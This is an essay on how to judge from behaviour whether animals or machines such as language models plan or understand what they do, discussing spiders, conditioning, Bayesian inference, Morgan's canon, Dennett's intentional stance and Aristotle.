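# How to Judge from Behaviour Whether an Animal or Machine Understands What It Is Doing

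## The question and the terms it needs

Much of what animals do suits events that have not happened yet. An orb-weaving spider builds its web before any fly arrives, and philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether the spider foresees the fly. Other animals and machines raise the same question. A digger wasp stocks a burrow with paralysed prey for a larva that has not yet hatched. A New Caledonian crow may keep hold of a stick after using it as a tool, as if it expected to need the stick again. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can pick out candidate rhymes before it starts the line that will end in one of them, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

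*Apparent foresight* is behaviour that suits a later event, whatever causes the behaviour. *Geometric regularity in webs of non‐orb‐weaving spiders* describes orb-web building as a highly stereotyped sequence, and Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, note that even in the tiniest orb-weaving species, spiderlings seem to weave as precisely as their mothers. That looks like a *fixed procedure*, a built-in or learned routine that runs without comparing possible outcomes. (Older authors call it mechanism, nature or instinct.) But the same review describes spiders that remember the type, size and location of a single catch, and spiders that alter their webs after earlier catches. According to *Phenotypic plasticity in an extended phenotype*, the cobweb spider *Campanicola campanulata* builds a smaller capture area with fewer sticky-footed threads when ants are plentiful.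 So web-building uses information, but this doesn't show that the spider pictures tomorrow's ants. A rule that refers only to the past, such as "after good hunting, build less", could produce similar webs.

### Anticipating, planning and understanding

Someone who says that an animal or machine "knows what it is doing" is making up to three claims at once. The example of a driver with a weak car battery shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

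*Anticipation* is responding now to something that usually comes next, whether or not one has a representation of it. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and helps to guide behaviour. For example, a driver tenses as she turns the key on cold mornings because the engine usually coughs and dies. Her flinch counts as anticipation even though she didn't choose it to bring about any result.

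Now suppose she expects the car not to start in the morning, so the evening before, she parks at the top of a slope where she can start the engine by rolling downhill in gear. This is *planning*, which means choosing a present action because of a represented future outcome. *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure* similarly defines a plan as a series of imagined actions together with their expected effects. Yet she may have learned the trick from a neighbour without knowing why it works. If the tank were empty, she would then roll to the bottom of the hill and not understand why the engine hadn't started.

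A mechanic would not be baffled, because he knows that the turning wheels turn the engine, which is normally the starter motor's job. He can tell her without trying it that the trick won't work with an empty tank or with most automatic gearboxes. *Understanding*, in this sense, means grasping why an action works and being able to use that knowledge in new circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) also uses the example of car mechanics, who understand engines well enough to make sense of unfamiliar ones and to work out how a change in one part will affect the others.

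Evidence for the flinch is therefore no evidence for the parking, and clever parking is weak evidence for any knowledge of engines.

Conscious experience is a separate question. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. People often feel sure that they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether some kinds of understanding require consciousness. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, treat experience as a further requirement that an account of understanding may add, and note that no measure of it is widely accepted. Requiring such a measure first would therefore prevent a judge from assessing whether the crow plans.

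### In the system, or in whatever shaped it

An alarm clock rings in time for the morning train because its owner read the timetable and set it. The intelligence behind a result can belong to a designer rather than to the thing that produces it, and evolution can produce well-suited behaviour without any intelligence. Spiders whose webs caught little left fewer descendants, so the surviving web-building routine works for catching flies even if no spider ever thought about one. *Ants Can Anticipate the Following Quantity in an Arithmetic Sequence* notes that hormones and changes in the environment control inborn seasonal behaviour, which requires no sense of the future. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* allows that a set of inborn rules may often produce near-optimal timing, even for long-distance migration.

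Chen and colleagues give an artificial example of two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of measured falls. EQUATION computes it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. But LOOK-UP can't give an answer for a time that is missing from its table, while EQUATION still can. LOOK-UP's good answers are the work of the people who measured the falls. Whether its higher score gives it the better claim to understand falling objects depends on whether understanding is good performance itself or something inside the system for which performance is only evidence. If understanding has to carry over to new circumstances, EQUATION has the better claim, which the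 score on familiar questions doesn't show.

A system can still earn credit for what it does with a structure that came from outside, but the credit has to match the ability. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, points out that someone reading a map relies on another person's survey but can find routes the surveyor never considered. Wu imagines two systems that hold the same map of six places and run the same search procedure on it. They give the same answers to every question about the map, including which places connect, which are reachable and which route is shortest. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections in a different network of six places. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using the old one, a difference that no questions about the first map could have revealed. Wu doesn't claim that any language model resembles the second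 system. The case shows only that skill in using a structure doesn't establish whether the user could have learned it from evidence.

### Two kinds of conditioning

Evolution or a designer can shape behaviour before an individual ever acts. Learning shapes it during the individual's life, and the simplest forms of learning can also produce behaviour that looks like foresight.

In *classical conditioning*, one event regularly comes before another, and the animal starts to respond to the earlier one. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that had regularly come before food. In *instrumental conditioning*, a reward follows something the animal does, and the animal then does it more often. A rat learns to press a lever for food this way. Japyassú and Laland cite evidence for both kinds of learning in jumping spiders, which can associate vibrations with other stimuli. Some of these spiders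 hunt other spiders by sending false vibrations through their webs, and they learn by trial and error which signals work.

A stimulus that leads to reward can also become rewarding itself, through a kind of learning called *conditioned reinforcement*. For example, a dog trainer who clicks a clicker before each biscuit soon has a dog that will work for the click. Conditioned reinforcement lets an animal learn a long chain of actions one link at a time, because each action leads to something that has already become rewarding. To an outside observer, the finished chain looks like a plan for reaching the food at the end.

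Classical conditioning gives an animal anticipation but doesn't require planning. Instrumental conditioning is harder to classify. A rat may press a lever because it represents the food that will follow, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the press, and we can't tell which from the pressing alone. Learning and planning are also not entirely separate. *What are the essential cognitive requirements for prospection (thinking about the future)?* argues that the ability to represent the future is itself built on learning which actions go with which outcomes. So the fact that an animal learned a behaviour doesn't by itself rule out planning, but anyone who claims the animal planned has to show that planning explains the behaviour better than learning alone.

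### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with (in present systems) billions of adjustable numbers, that a developer trains to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called *tokens*, are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list layer by layer based on the text before it. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then only the sport if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

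In training, the developer's software compares those probabilities with the token that came next in an existing document, then slightly changes the adjustable numbers so that this token would have been a little more probable. It does this over enormous quantities of text. To generate text, the software runs the model once, uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the output grows by one token at a time, it is surprising to find preparation for a rhyme several words ahead.

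Developers then train most models further on examples of instructions and good replies. Human raters mark the outputs they prefer, and training makes similar outputs more frequent, a process at least related to instrumental conditioning. Developers also train some models to produce intermediate "reasoning" tokens before the answer. A finished model's adjustable numbers normally do not change during use.

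People often conclude too quickly that fluent text proves human-like understanding, or that next-token training proves there is no understanding at all. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats these conclusions as mirror images. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) object to the second in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, because we can infer little from the training objective about how a network meets it. A network could predict the next word from a vast tally of which words tend to follow which, or from something much more organised. Keller and Eisenmann compare the objective with evolution's, which amounts to staying alive and reproducing, yet has led to animals that defend territories and form social bonds. A simple goal can therefore produce complicated means. The comparison removes an argument against planning in language models, but evidence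 that they do plan has to come from testing them or looking inside them.

### How much a result should change the verdict

When an animal passes a test of planning, the *likelihood ratio* measures how much the result should change a judge's view. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The judge multiplies the odds held before the test (the prior odds) by this ratio to get the odds after it (the posterior odds).

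Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4 that the animal plans rather than follows some particular fixed procedure, which is a probability of one in five. A planner would pass the test with probability 0.9, and an animal following the procedure with probability 0.3, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. If the animal passes, multiplying 1 to 4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting animals gives the same result. Of 100 such animals, 20 plan and 80 don't. If 18 of the planners and 24 of the others pass, planners make up 18 of the 42 that pass, or about 43%.

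The numbers are illustrative, and real experiments seldom supply them so readily, but the pattern is general. The animal did what a planner does nine times out of ten, yet planning is still a little less likely than not, because the rival explanation also predicts a pass fairly often and was more likely to begin with. How far a result shifts the odds depends on how much the two probabilities differ. A spider that foresaw flies would have its web up before they came, and so would a spider running an inherited routine. Both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the finished web leaves the odds almost unchanged.

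The same arithmetic applies to failures. With the numbers above, a planner fails one time in ten and the rival seven times in ten, so a failure would leave the odds of planning at 1 to 28, a probability of one in 29. That is fairly decisive only if a capable animal rarely fails. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) describe a case where this assumption was wrong. An experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs do badly at finding the reward, and early researchers concluded that they can't keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracts them. Even a dog with the ability would often fail this test, so failing is weak evidence that a dog lacks it. Voudouris and colleagues use "under-attribution" for denying a system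 an ability it has, and "over-attribution" for crediting it with one it lacks. They find under-attribution in AI research too, where some of the apparent weakness of language models at adding large numbers comes from how the models split digits into tokens.

A judge should therefore decide exactly what is being claimed before looking at the evidence. Chen and colleagues recommend naming the system first (the trained model alone, say, or the model together with its search tools and the person prompting it), then what it supposedly understands, and then the sense of "understands". The judge should next name the rival explanation, since an inborn routine, a conditioned response and a remembered answer would each pass and fail different tests. Only then should the judge ask how impressive the behaviour is and whether the rival explanation would also produce it. Checks for hidden cues and remembered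 answers should come early, because a cue discovered late can invalidate every earlier result. The judge should then change the situation and set unfamiliar tasks, chosen so that the claim and the rival explanation predict different results, and examine what goes on inside the system where someone can open it up. The verdict comes last and should credit the system only with the ability that the tests picked out.

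## Why behaviour looks purposeful, and Morgan's rule against over-reading it

People see purpose in movement before asking whether the moving thing could have a purpose. This habit is usually useful, but it means that anyone judging the behaviour has partly made up their mind before any test.

### Goals in moving shapes

Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) describes a film of about two and a half minutes in which cardboard shapes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, move around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 wrote about living things, nearly always people (two saw birds), and 19 of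 them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has planned to meet a woman, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

A second group of 36 was told to treat the movements as human actions, so their answers show how closely viewers agree, but not how often people do this unprompted. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house to get away from the fight. When 44 other women saw the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied far more. The large triangle was a prisoner in one and a father quarrelling with his wife in another. The shapes were the same in both versions, so the earlier agreement must have come largely from the order and timing of the movements.

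Whoever moved the cardboard between exposures had goals, and the viewers mistakenly attributed them to the cardboard. Similarly, the alarm clock that rings in time for the train serves the purpose of the person who set it.

Infants respond to simpler displays in a related way. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) used habituation, which relies on infants looking less and less at a repeated display and then longer at something they don't expect. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. The barrier then disappeared, and the small circle either made the same jump again or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, which no longer served any purpose, even though the straight path was the new movement. Other infants, who had seen the circle jump from the start with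 nothing in its way, showed no such difference, so the first group wasn't simply more interested in jumps.

Infants can also work out a missing part of the scene. According to Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, infants who see a ball jump while passing behind a screen infer that the screen hides a barrier. And when one ball has been chasing another, infants look longer if it catches up and rolls past than if it stops beside the other ball.

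Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, suggest that these infants take a "teleological stance". They relate the circle's action to the present obstacle and the later end state, without crediting the circle with a desire or supposing that it represents either one. They notice apparent foresight but take no position on its cause. Adults seem to go on to supply a cause, judging from the bullies and lovers they saw in the film.

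In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely identify two functions of this early inclination, predicting what someone will do next and learning from other people's actions. Prediction can succeed even if the goal exists only in the observer's description. Someone who expects a robot vacuum cleaner to head for its charger will step out of its way in time, whatever is going on inside the machine.

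People may also see purpose too often. Justin Barrett, who was trying to explain the origins of religion, proposed that humans evolved to over-detect agents because false alarms did little harm (reviewed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that running from a rustling bush does 1 unit of harm, in wasted effort, and failing to run from a hidden predator does 100. It is then better to run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 100, and at that threshold 99 alarms out of 100 are false. Nobody can measure how much such mistakes harmed our ancestors, so this remains a plausible story about origins. But if it is even roughly right, a vivid impression of purpose is weak evidence of actual purpose.

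### Working backwards from a path to a goal

An observer who infers a goal from a path is solving a planning problem in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and looks for a good route, while the observer starts with the route and asks which goal would have made it a good one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

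The last term is how probable the goal was beforehand. The term before it is how probable those actions would be for someone who had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the product for every goal under consideration, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1. (The full version also makes every term depend on the surroundings, such as where the walls are.)

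To find P(actions | goal), Baker and colleagues assume that the mover prefers short routes but sometimes takes a longer one. Each route gets a weight that shrinks exponentially with its length, and a number, β, sets how fast. The mover almost always takes the shortest route when β is high and chooses erratically when it is low.

This small example treats each route as a single choice. A beetle walks towards a wall with a gap in it. A lamp and a rotting log are beyond the wall, the lamp near its top end and the log lower down. The lamp is 14 steps away round the top of the wall and 16 through the gap. The log is 18 steps away round the top and 14 through the gap. With β = 0.5, a route of length *L* has weight e^(−0.5*L*).

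- If the beetle wants the lamp, going round the top saves 2 steps. The weights of the two routes are in the ratio e¹ to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, so it goes round the top with probability 0.73.
- If it wants the log, going round the top wastes 4 steps. The ratio is e⁻² to 1, or about 0.14 to 1, so it goes round the top with probability 0.12.

The beetle goes round the top. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, the probability that it is heading for the lamp is now 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. If the gap were bricked up, the top route would be the only way to reach either goal. The beetle would then take that route with probability 1 whichever goal it had, so the same walk would leave the odds even. The detour was informative only because the beetle could have taken a shortcut to the log and didn't.

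People reason in much this way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animated dots moving through simple mazes with three marked goals, and stopped each animation partway to ask which goal the dot was heading for. When a dot went round a wall that had a gap in it, participants rated the goal that the gap led to as less likely. The best model, which allowed a dot to change goals occasionally, had a correlation of 0.97 with their average ratings. A crude rule that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards had a correlation of 0.96. The difference came mainly from a few trials in which the latest moves were ambiguous and only the earlier path indicated the goal. The difference was larger when 23 participants had to predict a dot's route from a new starting point after seeing several earlier routes. A model that allowed for a stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their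 predictions, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the crude rule.

### The hypothesis that is missing from the list

However, the experimenters had already told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, and the models were built on the same assumption. This is reasonable in a study of how people infer goals, but someone who wants to know whether a beetle has a goal at all can't use the method unchanged.

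If the lamp and the log are the only hypotheses, their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the beetle does. Suppose it walks in a strange loop that a lamp-seeker would make with probability 0.002 and a log-seeker with probability 0.0005. The formula divides by the total, so it gives the lamp 80% even though the loop was very unlikely under both hypotheses. An observer can also make a goal fit better by adding that the beetle was careless (a lower β), changed its mind or stopped somewhere on the way. Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, and that a long enough series of intermediate goals will fit any path as closely as one likes. They therefore give complicated goals a lower prior probability. This favours simple goals over complicated ones, but it doesn't account for the possibility that there is no goal.

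The remedy is to add a fixed procedure to the list. Suppose the beetle meets the wall just above the gap, and some beetles turn left at any obstacle and keep walking along it. A beetle with this habit would go round the top with probability, say, 0.95. The habit gets half the prior probability, and the rest is split between the lamp and the log.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of going round the top | Product | Posterior |
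|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the lamp | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.183 | 27% |
| Heading for the log | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 4% |
| Following the wall | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 69% |

The probability that the lamp is the beetle's goal has fallen from 86% to 27%, although the beetle did nothing different. These numbers are invented, and someone who thought wall-following was rare would get a different answer. But the first calculation implicitly gave wall-following a probability of zero. Baker and colleagues outline a two-level model that avoids this. The upper level compares kinds of explanation (an intentional agent, an animal without intentions, an inanimate object), and the lower level compares particular explanations within each kind, such as one goal against another.

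### Minds in chatbots

Chatbots give an impression of purpose without moving, because they produce language. Freire and colleagues recount that Descartes thought the only reliable outward sign of thought was using words to suit endlessly varied circumstances. For centuries no machine could do this, so nobody had to decide whether one that could was thinking.

Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA could not understand its users, but people credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues in its replies. Researchers now call this kind of over-reading the "ELIZA effect". The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that present language models are a different case, because the impression of understanding soon fades in conversation with ELIZA but lasts with them. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can also decline in long conversations with language models,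 and that a lasting impression could be a stronger ELIZA effect. They propose the term *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in clouds, for perceiving a mind in text that resembles what minds produce. They claim that this perception can be much stronger than the evidence for it, not that it is always wrong.

Survey results depend a good deal on the question. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 people in the United States how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and about two-thirds chose something above the lowest possible rating. That shows reluctance to rule experience out, not belief that ChatGPT has it. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds often separate *experience* (pain, pleasure, hunger), which this survey asked about, from *agency* (planning, self-control,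 communication), and someone may attribute a lot of one to a chatbot and none of the other. *Six misconceptions about large language models* cites nationally representative studies which found that the public sees AI as increasingly human-like, and that the metaphors people use for it are related to how far they trust it. It also cites experiments in which human-like features in an interface changed users' judgements of a system's accuracy and risk. An interface can change while the model stays the same, so such judgements partly reflect the interface.

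What people read into behaviour also depends on the observer. In a study described by Freire and colleagues, Nicolas Spatola and colleagues asked people to interpret scenes of humans interacting with robots. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs (that objects and places can have life or spirit) were readier to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Western participants with stronger animistic beliefs were readier to attribute emotion, but not thought.

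Technical training doesn't remove the habit, at least from people's writing. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a program to score the abstracts of computer science papers. The program estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it" in place of a word such as "model". Among papers that mention language models, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. The program measures only wording, and a researcher who writes that a model "knows" something may mean only that it answers correctly. Still, Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the assumptions behind such words affect research, for example when researchers assess models with tests designed for people.

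We would expect a fluent, considerate reply from a considerate writer, but also from a program trained on the work of many considerate writers. Such a reply from a chatbot is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot is considerate, however strong an impression it makes.

### Romanes's cat and Morgan's dog

Students of animal behaviour faced this problem in the nineteenth century. In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), George Romanes, a younger colleague of Darwin's, collected reports of clever animals from naturalists, correspondents and his own household. One report described how his coachman's cat would jump up at a door, hang from the handle with one forepaw, press the thumb-piece of the latch with the other, and push against the doorpost with its hind legs. Romanes reasoned that the cat must have watched people use the latch and inferred that a paw could do what a hand did. Cats like this,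 he wrote, have "a very definite idea as to the mechanical properties of a door".

Romanes tried to restrict himself to competent observers and looked for independent reports of the same thing, and there is no reason to doubt that the cat opened the door. But the story begins when the cat could already do it, and nobody had recorded how many times it had jumped at the door before or what else it had tried. Such stories are also a biased sample, because people write to naturalists about cats that open doors and not about cats that fail to. If one cat in a thousand hit on the trick by luck, a country with a million cats could produce a thousand such stories.

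Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier called Tony who could let himself out of the front gate. Tony would put his head between the railings under the latch, lift it, and wait for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony had wanted to get out to the road, had pushed his head through the railings in one place after another, and had once happened to raise the latch. It took nearly three weeks before he went straight to the right spot without fumbling. Instrumental conditioning accounts for all of this, but the finished performance shows no trace of it, so a visitor would have thought that Tony understood latches.

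In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan turned the lesson into a rule that became known as Morgan's canon. Under this rule, we may not interpret an action as the outcome of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". Morgan placed learning from the results of one's actions lower on this scale than reasoning about why they have those results. Tony had the lower ability, which Morgan called intelligence, but gave no evidence of the higher one.

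Morgan thought investigators have to interpret animal minds by analogy with their own, and he wanted them to do it with more discipline. In a later edition he added that the canon doesn't rule out a higher interpretation when there is already independent evidence that the animal has the higher ability. Although Morgan didn't intend this, later psychologists often took the canon as a reason to keep minds out of the study of animals altogether.

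### Is the lower explanation simpler, more probable or only safer?

Many people defend the canon as an application of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation. Morgan himself rejected this defence. He admitted that saying an animal reasoned often seems simpler than tracing a long history of trial and error, but replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

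Simplicity can also favour different explanations, depending on how it is measured. Suppose a monkey hides food from a rival who is watching, from one who is behind a rock but could step out, and from one who can hear but not see. Three separate learned rules would explain this, and so would one ability to keep track of what the rival can perceive. The rules involve a simpler kind of process, but the single ability requires fewer assumptions. The primatologist Frans de Waal has stressed a third measure, the number of evolutionary changes an explanation requires. If humans and chimpanzees, which are close relatives, behave alike in similar circumstances, fewer changes are needed if they inherited the same psychological process than if each acquired its own. This argument helps little with a spider, and not at all with a language model, which shares no ancestor with us.

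Morgan justified his rule with an argument from evolution. He thought that higher abilities develop out of lower ones, and that species can have them in different proportions, so we can't assume that an animal with the lower has much of the higher. The philosopher Elliott Sober concluded in *Morgan's Canon* (1998) that this argument doesn't justify a general preference for lower explanations. Similarly, counting is a more common skill than long division, since everyone who can do long division can also count. That doesn't mean a child who writes down the right answer to a long division problem got it by counting. How common an ability is affects its prior probability, but we still have to ask how well it would produce this particular performance.

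The remaining argument for the canon is that it is safe. People readily read too much into behaviour, so a rule that leans the other way might correct them. I think this is the best case for the canon, but it supports a correction rather than a ban on higher explanations. If a kitchen scale reads 200 grams too high, the cook should subtract 200 grams, not assume that the bowl is empty. Someone clever enough can nearly always think of a lower explanation, so a judge who applied the canon strictly would almost never credit an animal with anything more. Sober objects that this treats over-attribution as a mistake but not under-attribution. Whether that is safe depends on how much harm each mistake does, as it did with the rustling bush.

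In *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), Simon Fitzpatrick adds that it is often unclear which process counts as lower. A long chain of conditioned responses may need more memory than a short piece of reasoning. The problem is worse for artificial systems. Storing millions of answers may take up more of a network's capacity than a general method would, even though reciting a stored answer looks lower than working one out.

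In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), Cameron Buckner coins the word *anthropofabulation* for the bias of judging animals against an inflated picture of what people do. An experimenter may demand that a crow solve a problem by pure insight, without asking whether a person would. Most people open an unfamiliar gate partly by trial and error, rattling it a few times first.

Cecilia Heyes and Sara Shettleworth are often counted as defenders of the canon, but they defend a narrower position. In *Simple Minds* (2012), Heyes agrees with the critics that nobody has justified the canon, and rejects what she calls simple-mindedness, the assumption that explanations from associative learning (classical and instrumental conditioning) should automatically be preferred. She objects just as much to "association-blindness", the failure to consider such explanations at all. Associative learning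 occurs in a very wide range of species and shapes much complex human behaviour, so it should be considered even when the behaviour looks clever. Shettleworth similarly argues in *Clever Animals and Killjoy Explanations in Comparative Psychology* (2010) that simple mechanisms can produce surprisingly clever results, in people as well as in other animals, and that an investigator who looks only for human-like abilities will tend to miss these mechanisms.

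Neither argument depends on ranking mental processes as higher or lower. Conditioning was a good explanation of Tony's trick because dogs are known to learn that way and Morgan had watched Tony do so. The first fact raises the explanation's prior probability, and the three weeks of fumbling are much more probable if Tony learned by conditioning than if he understood latches from the start.

### Comparing how well each hypothesis predicts

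Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule that we should accept an explanation, whether it appeals to a higher or a lower process, only if the evidence favours it over its rivals. When the evidence favours neither, we should say that we don't know yet, whereas under the canon we would choose the lower process.

Even with this change, there is still a reason to prefer definite explanations, because they can make sharper predictions. Suppose an animal can take any of eight routes. A particular rule gives one route a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other seven, or about 0.014 each. The claim that the animal "has some goal or other" makes all eight equally likely, at 0.125 each. If the animal takes the predicted route, the result favours the rule by 0.9 ÷ 0.125, or about 7 to 1. If it takes any other route, the result favours the vague claim by nearly 9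 to 1. A vague hypothesis is never badly wrong, but only because it never predicts any route with much confidence. The claim that the animal "learned some association or other" is just as vague, so a sceptic has to say which association, and what the animal would do next if it had learned that one.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, carried out a comparison of this kind. Their question was whether language models choose moves in a game by inferring what the opponent believes and intends, which they call mentalizing. In one game the player is an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player's choices. The researchers fitted several rival accounts to the moves:

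- The player follows a fixed strategy and learns nothing from round to round.
- The player learns which choice has been paying off and doesn't represent the opponent at all.
- The player predicts the opponent from the opponent's past moves.
- The player also allows for the effect of its own moves on what the opponent will do.

The last account fitted the 67 human players best, though its lead over the fixed strategy was only a little more than twice the standard error. Sohail and colleagues also tested whether a simulated player following that account would behave as the human players had. This check guards against the beetle's problem, because an account that won only because the others were worse would fail to reproduce the players' behaviour.

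Scores alone would have been misleading here. The researchers asked some of the models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. With this instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8 and predicted the opponent better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were worse than chance, so accurate insight into the opponent does not explain its gain. Across the human and model groups, average payoff rose with how often the players switched between working and shirking (a correlation of 0.735, from only eight groups), so some of the gain may have come from becoming less repetitive.

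Sohail and colleagues conclude that language models showed signs of mentalizing in both games, to degrees that differed markedly between developers and model sizes. This conclusion depends on the explanations they thought to compare. But they described the lower explanation in enough detail that it could be tested and rejected, which Morgan's canon doesn't require.

### Dennett's intentional stance

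The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that successfully predicting a system's behaviour from goals and beliefs is more than just evidence that the system has them. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves by calculating the state of every circuit (the physical stance) or by using knowledge of its program (the design stance). In practice, she assumes that the computer wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger, so she expects it to move the queen. She is taking the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires.

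Dennett claims that there is little more to having beliefs and desires than being reliably predictable in this way. But he thinks talk of beliefs is justified only when it predicts things that we couldn't otherwise predict in practice. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the universe and wants to stay there, but anyone who knows that it is a heavy piece of furniture can already predict that it will stay put. With people, talk of beliefs constantly meets this test. If a woman says on the telephone that she will be home by six with a bottle of wine, her husband can make a good guess at where she will be at six, and no physicist could match it by calculating the motions of her particles.

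On this view, if goals predict a crow's behaviour better than anything else we could use, then asking whether the crow *really* has a goal is asking for something extra that may not exist. The view also explains why inverse planning can work even when we know nothing about what is inside whatever is moving.

The main objection is that two systems could be equally predictable even if only one of them understands what it is doing. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to every conversation that could occur within a fixed length of time. The machine only looks up replies, like the falling-object program LOOK-UP on an enormous scale. We could predict its side of a conversation by supposing that it has beliefs and wants to be helpful, but the people who wrote the replies did all the thinking. If Block is right, intelligence depends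 partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so successful prediction alone is not enough to show that a system is intelligent.

Dennett replies that nobody could build such a machine. Even with only a thousand possible remarks at each of twenty turns, it would need to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than any physical memory could hold. A real system that copes with so many possibilities must use a more compact method than looking up answers. This is a strong reply, and it means that success over a wide enough range of situations is some evidence of how a system works inside. But the argument rules out only one bad mechanism, and only when the range is wide. A spider in its usual place would be expected to build the same web whether it wants flies or is following an inherited routine, so a judge has to compare the two explanations in situations where they predict different webs.

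## What uniform and unhesitating success shows

A spider builds its web without hesitating, usually succeeds the first time, and produces much the same web as its neighbours. People who had to invent a fly trap would pause, make mistakes and probably build different traps. Philosophers have discussed this contrast since antiquity, and many have concluded that unhesitating, uniform success is a sign of a fixed procedure. The argument has some merit, but it combines observations that differ greatly in strength, and the ancient authors it draws on didn't all reach that conclusion.

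### Aristotle, Seneca and Aquinas

In *Physics (Selections)*, Aristotle discusses spiders as part of a more general question, whether things in nature happen for a purpose or by coincidence. Rain makes corn grow but doesn't fall for that purpose. A sceptic might likewise say that front teeth come up sharp by necessity, and that they are good for tearing only by luck. Aristotle replies by treating uniformity as evidence of purpose. Teeth come up this way always or nearly always, and he says coincidences aren't so regular. Since he thinks such things are either coincidences or for a purpose, he concludes that teeth are for a purpose.

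But the purpose doesn't have to be in anyone's mind. Aristotle notes that spiders and ants make things "neither by art nor after inquiry or deliberation", so people wonder whether they work by intelligence or by some other ability. He then turns to plants, which send their roots down for nourishment, and nobody thinks a root deliberates.

He adds that it would be absurd to deny a purpose just because we don't see the agent deliberating, since "Art does not deliberate." By "art" he means a skill such as shipbuilding or medicine. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, explained in his commentary on the *Physics* that a harpist who deliberated over every chord would look like a beginner. On this view, spiders and masters of a craft both act without hesitation, though later readers took a lack of hesitation as a mark of mechanism.

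Aristotle's choice between coincidence and purpose leaves out a possibility that his own sceptic raised. The sceptic suggested that creatures whose parts happened to suit them survived, while others died out, like the human-faced oxen imagined by the philosopher Empedocles. Aristotle objected that chance can't explain why teeth come up the same way every time. Inheritance explains this regularity, because offspring get the same useful teeth, or the same web-building routine, as their parents.

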